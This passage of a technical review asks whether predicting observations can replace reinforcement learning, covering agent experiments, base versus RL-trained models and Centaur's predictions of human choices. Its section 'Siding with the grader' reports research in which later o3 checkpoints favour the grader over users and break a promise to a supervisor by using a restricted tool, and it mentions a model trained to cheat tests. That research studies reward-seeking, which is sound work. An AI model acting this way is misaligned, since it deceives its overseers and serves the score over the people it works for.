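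When actions were listed, training on true replies raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Training on coin flips produced 73% of that gain, and training on mismatched replies produced 89%. The comparison between true and mismatched replies is the most informative because prediction accuracy differed by 30 points but success differed by less than 3. One agent trained on mismatched replies wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, heated it anyway, and completed the task.

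Much of the improvement came from fewer basic mistakes. Even when given the list, the untrained model failed to carry out an action on 63% of its steps. After any of the three kinds of training, this fell to between 14% and 20%. The untrained model spent a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of actions, compared with 2% to 3% for the trained models. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often before choosing.

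It's less clear why coin flips would have this effect. On average they favour no answer over any other, so the reward can't teach the model anything about the game. One possible cause is a small bonus for varied output, which all three training conditions included. More varied output could help an agent break out of loops and solve more tasks at least once in 64 attempts. Che and colleagues describe how the agents' behaviour changed but don't isolate the cause.

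When the prompt didn't list the actions, the agent trained on true replies did worst of the three trained agents, both on single attempts and on coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once. This is surprising, because knowing what actions do should help more when an agent has to come up with its own. The agent trained on true replies failed to carry out an action on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched replies.

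Another control by Che and colleagues suggests caution about this ranking. They scored each group of eight predictions against the true replies, then randomly reassigned the scores within the group. The reassigned scores carry no information about which prediction is better, so training on them should have much the same effect as training on coin flips. But agents trained on them solved only 71.5% of tasks when actions were listed and 44.9% when they weren't, compared with 87.2% and 74.1% for agents trained on coin flips. Either the results depend heavily on how often a group contains both good and bad scores, or they vary a lot between training runs. The audit's confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between runs, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

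Training on true replies raised single-attempt success by 8.9 points over its own shuffled version when actions were listed, and by 2.8 points when they weren't. The corresponding gains for training on mismatched replies were 2.8 and 3.4 points. So correct information probably helped the agent choose well from a list, but there is no sign that it gave a special benefit when the agent had to invent its actions.

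### How far the audit reaches

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science. Training on true replies nearly doubled prediction accuracy, from 36.7% to 71.7%, but single-attempt success rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%. Coverage was 9.5% without training, 11.5% with true replies, 14.5% with mismatched ones and 16% with coin flips. The agents failed almost every attempt, so the order of the conditions means little. The more informative result is that a large improvement in prediction had only a small effect on success.

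Another test used distillation, where a student model learns to imitate the probabilities of a teacher that has seen the next reply. On ALFWorld with listed actions, students succeeded on 29.3% of attempts when the teacher had seen the true reply and 26.7% when it had seen a mismatched one. So the pattern isn't limited to GRPO. In a third test, coin-flip training raised the number of web-browsing tasks that an agent solved at least once from 70 to 80 out of 201. That test had no true-reply condition, so it provides no evidence about prediction.

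The audit's controls test what extra training can do by itself better than the format reward used by Yu and colleagues, which produced almost no gain. Once a model always uses the right format, every attempt in a group earns the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the model. Rewards set by coin flips keep differing between attempts, so they can keep changing the model until training ends. This may be why the two results seem to contradict each other.

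A defender of prediction could also object that a model's written predictions may not reflect everything it knows. Training on mismatched replies could have taught the model to give odd answers when asked for a prediction, without damaging the knowledge it uses to act. The apple example fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the audit shows that training a model to state better predictions isn't what improves its actions, but it doesn't show whether better internal knowledge would improve them. Researchers could test this with probes and edits like those used on the taxi network.

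The main experiments used one small model in two text games. The model had already learned from a lot of text and instructions before the experiments used prediction as a reward or a distillation target. None of them trained an agent from the start with prediction as its only objective. Che and colleagues also did not follow their training with RL on task success, the setup in which Yu and colleagues found the best results. Che and colleagues do cite a Rubik's cube experiment in which networks with a more accurate internal representation of the cube gained more from later RL.

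This criticism applies less to ECHO's main results. The comparison group received the same RL with the same rewards, so any general benefit of RL training should appear in both groups. But showing that the content of the replies matters would require a run of ECHO with shuffled replies. Such a control is even more important for the experiment without rewards, because its agents were compared only with themselves before the extra training.

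### Choosing by predicted outcomes

An agent can predict well without using its predictions to choose actions. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues found that in simulated control, models with better likelihood didn't reliably earn more reward. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, from November 2026, describes a method that connects prediction directly to choosing actions. In ALFWorld, opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces one short sentence that determines whether the task succeeds. A predictor treats both replies as text, so something else has to identify which one matters.

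The only reward is 1 for completing the task, with no discounting, so the method's value function estimates the probability of eventual success from a given situation. At each step, the agent proposes four actions. A separate world model, trained by log loss on real replies, predicts the environment's reply to each action, and the value function estimates the chance of success after that reply.

The researchers first tested this with an agent that had already had some RL, without training it further. The agent took one of its four proposed actions, and only the rule for choosing among them changed:

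| How the agent chose | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Most common of the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Highest value, replies predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Highest value, replies predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Highest value, real replies | 70.4% |

Better predictions did lead to better actions here. The trained world model's predictions gave the agent most of the benefit of knowing the real replies, even though the model predicted only 26% of replies exactly when they revealed new objects. When replies followed from what the agent had already seen, it predicted 99.7% of them exactly.

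The full method uses these comparisons during RL to teach the policy which actions to prefer and to improve the value function. Afterwards the policy acts alone. The researchers compared it with ordinary RL and with two other additions to it:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| RL on task success | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| With log loss on replies | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| With direct estimates of each action's value | 84.4% | 46.1% |
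| With values of predicted replies | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The method in the second row, which resembles ECHO, did very well in the easier game but gave no benefit in the harder one, based on a single training run per game. Valuing the predicted replies helped in both. In a simpler variant of the method, using a world model that stopped learning early lowered success from 88.4% to 76.3% on ALFWorld and from 47.2% to 38.7% on ScienceWorld. This suggests that accurate predictions matter when the agent's training depends on them, whereas the agent in the audit did not have to use its predictions.

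The network in the third row estimates each action's value directly from the returns of actions the agent took. It came within a few points of the full method on ALFWorld, which weakens the case for predicting replies at all. The full method also used about three to four times as much computing time as ordinary RL for a similar number of steps in the game. Both the value function and the policy learned from reward, so the result supports prediction as part of training, not as a replacement for the rest.

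### Writing a policy from the rules

An agent with a perfect, readable world model might not need to learn by trial and error. In November 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* by giving a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of games and simulated robots. The agent read the code for each environment, wrote an ordinary program to play it, and revised the program after watching it play. The finished program ran without any language model. In a StarCraft battle, for example, one program made ranged units retreat when an enemy came too close and shoot again once they were safe.

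These programs beat standard RL methods that don't use a world model in 15 of 16 tasks, usually with far less practice. In a game about finding a key and opening a door, the agent reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps of testing, while Dreamer 3 needed 400,000. In a set of instruction-following tasks, programs written without any demonstrations or test runs succeeded every time.

The coding agent had more trouble with precise movement, and Dreamer 3 did better at making a two-legged robot walk. When the agent had to work from fixed recordings instead of test runs, its programs averaged 59.9 on simulated running and hopping, compared with 80.6 for the best offline RL method. They also did badly at controlling a robotic hand. Knowing the equations of motion evidently doesn't make it easy to write a program that walks well.

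The experiment is relevant to extraction because it shows that a capable reader can sometimes turn a complete description of a world into a good policy with little effort. But source code is short, and people wrote it to be understood. A neural network that predicts equally well stores its knowledge across millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read a policy from them in the same way.

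The source code also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. With the code, the agent did better on 8 of the 16 tasks than it did with only task descriptions and test runs, equally well on 5 and worse on 3. The code helped much more when the agent had only recordings to learn from. On one set of kitchen tasks with few complete successes in the data, it raised the score from 40.9 to 96.2. In the other tasks, most of the ability must have come from the agent itself, which may also have known these public benchmarks from its training data.

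The result is incomplete evidence that predicting the next observation can replace other training objectives, for two reasons. First, the source code included the reward function, so the agent had an exact specification of what to maximise. Second, Zhang and colleagues did no RL on the new tasks, but OpenAI had already trained the coding agent extensively before the experiment. How much of the agent's skill came from predicting text depends on what RL adds to a base model.

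## Large language models before and after reinforcement learning

Companies train their strongest language models first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers, working programs or completed tasks. Researchers test a model on the same problems before and after RL to separate what each stage contributes.

### One attempt and 256 attempts

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tests whether this kind of RL lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Models attempted each problem up to 1,024 times, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

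One comparison used a model with 7 billion parameters and 821 competition problems that were not in its RL training:

| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps of RL | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps of RL | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) nearly tripled the success rate for single attempts, but the base model solved more problems with 256 attempts. On a 30-problem contest for American school students, the base model solved 23 problems over many attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

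The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that RL made single attempts far more successful but hardly changed which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. They draw a stronger conclusion, that base models overtake RL-trained ones when both have enough attempts. But three of the six RL algorithms they tried matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the competition problems, and all six did so on an easier set.

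Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score. Answers in the school contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest contest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model did so for four of six. The overall pattern was the same on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

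Another model had learned to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model trained with RL. It beat the base model however many attempts the two were given, so imitation had given it abilities that RL had not. Because imitating text is a form of next-observation prediction, this result seems to favour prediction, although the solutions were worth imitating partly because RL had improved the model that wrote them. Similarly, most of the skill that Gato imitated came from RL agents.

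*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a smaller model, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Random samples from the base model were already correct 23.5% of the time, and 64 samples per problem were enough to solve all 29. Much of the benefit of RL came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

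### Better answers without more training

If RL mainly makes good answers more probable, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by favouring answers that were already probable under the base model. If p(x) is the base model's probability for a whole answer x, their method aims to produce x with probability proportional to p(x)⁴, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

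The usual way to favour probable text, lowering the "temperature", sharpens the probabilities separately at each step. An example adapted from Karan and Du shows why this gives different results. Suppose a solution can begin by factoring an equation or by substituting a variable. Factoring leads to one possible answer and substitution to two:

| Complete answer | Base model | Each step sharpened | Whole answer sharpened |
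|---|---|---|---|
| Factor, then answer A | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Substitute, then answer B | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| Substitute, then answer C | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Sharpening each step favours substitution because it is the more common way to begin, whereas sharpening whole answers favours factoring because it leads to the single most probable answer. With whole answers, the choice of first step therefore depends on where it can lead, as it does in planning.

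Nobody can calculate p(x)⁴ for every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate the sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method:

1. The base model writes 192 tokens, the short pieces of text that it predicts one at a time.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program accepts the new version with the probability given below, and otherwise keeps the old one.
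4. After ten proposed rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The probability of accepting a new version is

min(1, [p(new)⁴ × q(old | new)] / [p(old)⁴ × q(new | old)]),

where q(new | old) is the probability that the rewriting step turns the old version into the new one. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some versions more often than others. No step uses a reward or checks whether the answer is right.

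Karan and Du compared the method with RL on a 7-billion-parameter base model that had trained on a lot of mathematics. The table gives the share of correct final answers, with one answer per problem:

| Method | Competition maths | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Each step sharpened | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole answers sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
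| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Without further training, the base model came within four points of the RL-trained version at maths and beat it at programming. Lowering the temperature alone produced more than three quarters of the improvement in maths. Karan and Du's largest reported margin over RL, 59.8 points in programming, is less informative because it comes from a different model, which had already been trained to follow instructions and which RL had made worse at programming.

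Sharpening whole answers also takes a lot of compute, because the model generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer. RL takes a lot of compute once, during training, and little for each answer after that. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) adapts sharpening to focus on places where the model is uncertain.

These results are good evidence for the extraction claim. They also support the weaker replacement claim, because a simple rule selects the answer. Like choosing the most probable move in chess, this rule removes scattered mistakes but not common ones. The comparison used a small RL run on one set of maths problems, so it can't show that sampling would match RL at the scale companies use.

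### What one success in a thousand shows

Suppose a base model produces a particular 500-token solution once in 1,000 attempts. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, 500 tokens chosen uniformly at random would match that solution with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. Picking out the solution therefore takes about 8,300 bits of information when starting from random text, but only about 10 when starting from the base model. The model has already excluded almost all the alternatives, which is strong evidence that it contains relevant knowledge.

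Success within about 1,000 attempts is weak evidence for extraction, because someone still has to generate those attempts and recognise the right one. A set of tests can identify a correct program, but there may be no such test for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, and a majority vote would choose one of the more common wrong answers. A success also shows less about a model the more attempts it took, since, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random text would contain every solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

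Developers use many attempts to judge base models before RL. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes doing so because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary widely between samples. This is a sensible way to measure potential, but a good score doesn't mean the base model is a useful assistant. The report also refers to a reasoning stage in the base model's training. If the text in that stage includes solutions written by RL-trained models, some of the base model's ability comes indirectly from RL.

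The number of attempts needed to succeed grows very quickly with the length of a task. If a task has 50 stages and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each stage to 99%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. RL has taught it no new kind of step in this example, but the model can now do a task that it couldn't do before in practice. Whether RL creates abilities or only reveals them therefore depends partly on how many attempts the base model should be allowed.

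### Whether RL can go beyond the base model

RL has no successful attempt to reinforce when the model never solves a problem, as happened with the command-line agents when all 16 attempts failed. The hardest problems therefore have no effect on training, even though the model might learn the most from them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a teacher's help. They sampled 256 solutions per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, then chose 10 of the harder problems within that limit and 10 just beyond it. The model first imitated structured solutions to these 20 problems, then trained with GRPO on a wider set. They repeated the process three times.

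This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over five models and three sets of maths problems. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend what a model can solve well beyond its original limit, and a few dozen examples were enough to start the process. But the examples came from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that RL alone could have produced the new methods. At least three of the five models had also had further training before the experiment.

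Work on combining skills gives a clearer idea of what RL might add. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that a model has to solve them together. Models trained on pairs of problems were tested on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of these chains, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL on single problems. Three larger models also improved, so what the models learned carried over to longer chains than they had practised. Because the comparison was with ordinary RL, it doesn't show how often the base models could have solved the chains with many attempts.

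*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) shows a limit of this process in an artificial task where a model applies several simple transformations in a row. When the researchers removed a third of the basic transformations from the RL examples, RL on the remaining examples did not restore the missing skills. Practising the missing transformations separately helped little with longer sequences, but practising sequences that contained them led to a substantial recovery. In this task at least, RL was good at combining skills only when the training examples required those combinations.

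Researchers still disagree about RL's general effect. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that RL constrains language models, whereas Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands what they can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether an RL-trained model would overtake its base model after much longer training. They found that coverage fell over 450 steps of repeated training on 2,000 maths problems, and a longer run on more varied tasks could turn out differently.

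### Starting with reward

Han, Pari and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that general intelligence requires reward-based pretraining. In their view, a model that first learns to predict human text acquires habits that later RL can't easily undo. For example, a model can reduce its loss on "5 + 3 = 8" by learning that an equals sign usually follows the second number, without learning to add. They point out that AlphaZero, which learned Go by RL from random play, surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo, which imitated human games before RL.

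Han and colleagues repeated this comparison on a 9-by-9 board. An agent trained by RL from scratch won every game against one that had only imitated games by 100 top players. Against agents that had imitated those games and then trained by RL, it won 66% of games when a weaker penalty kept those agents close to human play, and 92% when the penalty was stronger. The penalty therefore explains at least part of the from-scratch agent's advantage. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same best play. They included it because language models trained by RL without such a restraint can drift into gibberish that still earns reward.

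Another experiment asked a language model to find a vector at right angles to a given one:

| Training | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 89% |
| RL | 94% | 93% |
| Imitating bare answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |

The model trained to imitate answers without their reasoning learned to respond immediately, so RL had no intermediate reasoning to improve. Every version started from the same base model, which had learned by predicting text, so the result is evidence against imitating answers alone, not against pretraining on prediction.

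Han and colleagues also tested six models from 2024 on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. In the harder language, the average score was 12%, even though the prompt explained the rules. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive RL on reasoning, did far better than the others but almost never sorted five elements correctly. This result supports a role for RL but doesn't show that RL should come first, because o1 was first trained to predict text.

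Starting with reward is difficult in practice because a model that guesses randomly would rarely earn any. With 40,000 possible tokens, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²³ attempts. A base model avoids this problem because it already writes plausible answers, some of which earn a reward. Han and colleagues instead propose starting with artificial games that use few symbols, then transferring the learned reasoning to language. They give reasons to think this could work, such as the benefits of training on computer code before text, but they haven't demonstrated the transfer.

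### Sutton and Patel on what language models predict

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that base models give RL such a starting point. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a language model predicts what a person would say, while a model of the world predicts what will happen. When a language model talks to someone, the next token is its own action rather than the world's response. He also denied that predicting tokens is a goal, because it "doesn't change the world". Without a goal, he argued, no reply is better than another, so there is no truth about good replies that the model's prior knowledge could approximate.

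Patel replied that a language model, if asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton accepted this but objected that the model won't learn anything if the prediction is wrong. Patel then pointed to models that notice a mistake while solving a problem and change their approach. He also cited a model trained with RL that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that it surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, while an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

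In the notation used for the parcel arm, Sutton objects that models learn P(a | h), what people do, from text, but not P(o | h, a), what happens as a result. He overstates the contrast, because text also includes laboratory results, chess games and the output of computer programs, and predicting those means predicting what happened. But he is right that experience of one's own actions can provide information that such records lack, as it would on the two-button machine.

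Sutton's preferred agent also relies heavily on prediction. It has a policy, a value function, a way of representing its current situation and a "transition model", which predicts what will follow from its actions. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, including reward, which is a small but crucial part. Sutton's disagreement with the strong view is therefore narrower than it may appear from the interview. He accepts prediction as the main source of knowledge about the world, but he rejects human text as what the agent should predict, and he doesn't think prediction can replace a goal.

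In a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel notes that AlphaGo became superhuman despite starting from human data, although AlphaZero, which started without it, was better. Patel compares such data to fossil fuels, which people may need for a time even if something better eventually replaces them. The practical question is whether imitation helps a model learn from real outcomes later. Olympiad-level models suggest that it does, because nobody could have trained them by RL from scratch.

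Patel also describes imitation as RL with episodes one token long, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. The mathematics matches if the reward is the logarithm of the token's probability. But the prediction doesn't affect which token comes next in the training text, so the model still doesn't get the practice Sutton wants in dealing with the consequences of its actions.

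Patel concedes that RL on final results provides very little information. An attempt may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but its result provides at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each result provides only 0.011 bits on average, compared with 0.29 bits if it succeeds 5% of the time. This is another reason to start with a good predictor. It is also a reason to learn from everything the agent observes. Patel had heard that the simplest way of doing this doesn't work well, but ECHO's later results suggest that a more careful version can help.

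### Sutskever on value functions and generalisation

Two months later, Patel interviewed Sutskever (*Ilya Sutskever*), who had earlier given the best-known argument for prediction in terms of compression. Patel asked whether pretraining might implicitly produce something like a value function. Sutskever thought it could, but said this was "not 100% obvious". The theorem about values doesn't show whether this happens with text, because it applies to logs that record rewards. Books and websites describe many successes and failures but seldom record how well things were going at each step.

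Sutskever explained that in the simplest form of RL, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function could detect after 1,000 steps that an approach was failing, so training could discourage it immediately. He expects value functions to make RL more efficient but thinks RL could achieve the same results more slowly without them.

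Sutskever thought the more basic problem was that models generalised much worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did well after 100. RL may make this worse because companies have to choose the training tasks and may take inspiration from public tests. Pretraining required less choice, since developers used all the text they could get. Sutskever had also read on Twitter that companies were now using more computing power for RL than for pretraining. If so, small academic RL runs may be poor evidence of what RL contributes to the strongest systems.

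These are an experienced researcher's impressions, and Sutskever offered no measurements to support them. Their emphasis differs from that of the compression talk, where the difficulty was how to approach an ideal predictor. In 2025 Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, and he was looking for a different way to train them.

### Siding with the grader

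RL can also change a model's goals. The reward comes from a grader, usually a program that scores the model's output, and a model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers wanted. Both goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers wanted, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and reports. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The summary on OpenAI's website, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

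grader gap = (how often the first copy uses style f) − (how often the second copy uses style f),

where f is the style that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test.

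They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run that trained only for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to instructions in general.

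Another test made the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only with that tool:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty earned reward, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. In both cases, the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the reverse of what the grader rewarded.

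To check the method, the researchers trained other models, each to please one particular authority. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap for the authority it was trained to please. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

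The evidence that this tendency grows comes from a single RL run. All the o3 versions had already undergone some RL, so the study doesn't measure how a model trained only to predict would behave. No grader rewards such a model during training, but it could still imitate people who tell an examiner what the examiner wants to hear.

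## Predicting people, and whether human data set a ceiling

Suppose a colleague works beside the parcel arm and sometimes lifts a parcel off the belt. The next camera frame then depends on what the colleague decides, so predicting the log well requires predicting the colleague. The same is true of any environment with people in it, and of nearly all text. If the strong view of prediction is right, good models of human behaviour should appear without separate training.

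A model can be "human-like" by matching how often people in general make each choice, by matching what a particular person will choose, or by reaching the choice through a similar process. Suppose 70% of people prefer a safe option to a gamble, and each person's choice never changes. A model that gives everyone a 70% chance of choosing the safe option matches the average, but its log loss is 0.61 nats per choice. A model that correctly predicted each person's choice with certainty would have a loss of zero. Either model could be a table of numbers, with no process resembling deliberation.

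### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript follows one person through a whole session and includes the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and usually its result. The researchers then trained the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices by log loss, and called the trained model Centaur. The loss covered only the choices, so this training taught Centaur the participants' policy, P(a | h), but not what would happen to them next.

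They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. For comparison they used 14 psychological and statistical models, such as prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh gains and losses. The table gives the log loss in nats per choice:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
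| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models. It beat them in all but one experiment. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The test with three slot machines differed fairly little from the training data, because Psych-101 has tasks with two options and tasks with more than three. The logical reasoning test differed more, because the researchers had deliberately excluded such studies from the training data.

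The first row may matter more for the strong view than Centaur's wins do. Llama had no special training on experiments, yet it predicted almost as well as theories that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Those theories were at some disadvantage, however, because psychologists usually fit a model to each person, and here one set of parameters had to serve everybody. For the task with three slot machines, the parameters also came from a task with two, which may be why the psychological model did little better than giving each machine an equal chance (1.10).

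### Whether the model reads the task

People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last answer, that a model can exploit without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage over psychological models to such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat these models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it wasn't given earlier choices.

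Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur did best. It still beat the psychological models on all four without the instructions, and on two when given only the list of keys pressed. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychological models did. Centaur did best with the full prompt, but Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial cues. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks don't refute the research programme but do shift the burden of proof.

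The test with J is weaker than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant did, and the participant in the transcript often presses other keys. A perfect predictor would infer that this person is ignoring the instruction and will keep doing so, so it should not answer J, even though an assistant should.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained smaller language models on Psych-101, then removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments in stages. For a choice between k options, they measured

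retention = (ln k − loss with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt).

A score of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing evenly.

| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choices and a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

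So these models relied heavily on what participants saw and how their choices turned out. They needed the instructions much less, perhaps because what participants saw and the outcomes of their choices often reveal the task. When Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, the predictions hardly changed in a task with independent trials, but they did change in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

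A negative score means that a model did worse than uniform guessing. Such a model is confidently wrong, probably because it never saw such prompts in training. A model trained on choices alone should at least match uniform guessing, so the experiment doesn't measure how well choice patterns alone could predict people's choices. But it does make the shortcut an unlikely general explanation for these models' success, and Centaur learned from the same data in nearly the same way.

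Much of what the models learned was still specific to familiar experiments. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best language model without this training on Psych-101, but only three of them did on 18 experiments outside it. Larger models generalized better to the new experiments, although size made little difference on the familiar ones.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

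A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave unlike that person when it has to continue from its own choices instead of theirs. For example, if someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it never switches.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in Centaur. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one after 50 trials. Centaur predicted recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it received its own choices as the record, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The recorded choices came from a simple learning program, so this result isn't about people. The paper also used human data from a card-sorting test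 that was not in Centaur's training. There, a psychological model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them, while Centaur kept applying old rules far more often than people did.

Namazova and colleagues' results conflict with those of Binz and colleagues on the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone and found that it earned and explored about as much as people did, scoring 54.1 points against their 52.8. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the trials ran out, and found no human-like effect of the horizon. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since a player can earn as much as people do without making choices in the same pattern.

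Simulated participants seem safest to use when one choice doesn't affect the next. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can hold for real people. The study's task resembled one in Centaur's training data, gave participants no feedback and consisted of independent trials.

### Base models and assistants as predictors of people

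Companies turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines imitation of good answers with RL. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects a model's predictions of people, using Psych-201, a new dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved.

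A likely reason is that reasoning training rewards correct answers, while an accurate model of people has to reproduce their mistakes. However, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether base or post-trained models predict people better depends on the task. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions in games of several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and it was also the better predictor more often for choices between lotteries.

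Shapira and colleagues think that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. That helps when people act much as the textbook recommends, but not once they start to retaliate or return favours. In the longer games, participants played against language models, though most didn't know it, so the results may not carry over fully to games between people. Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier work by Suh and colleagues in which post-trained models were much worse than base models at predicting opinions.

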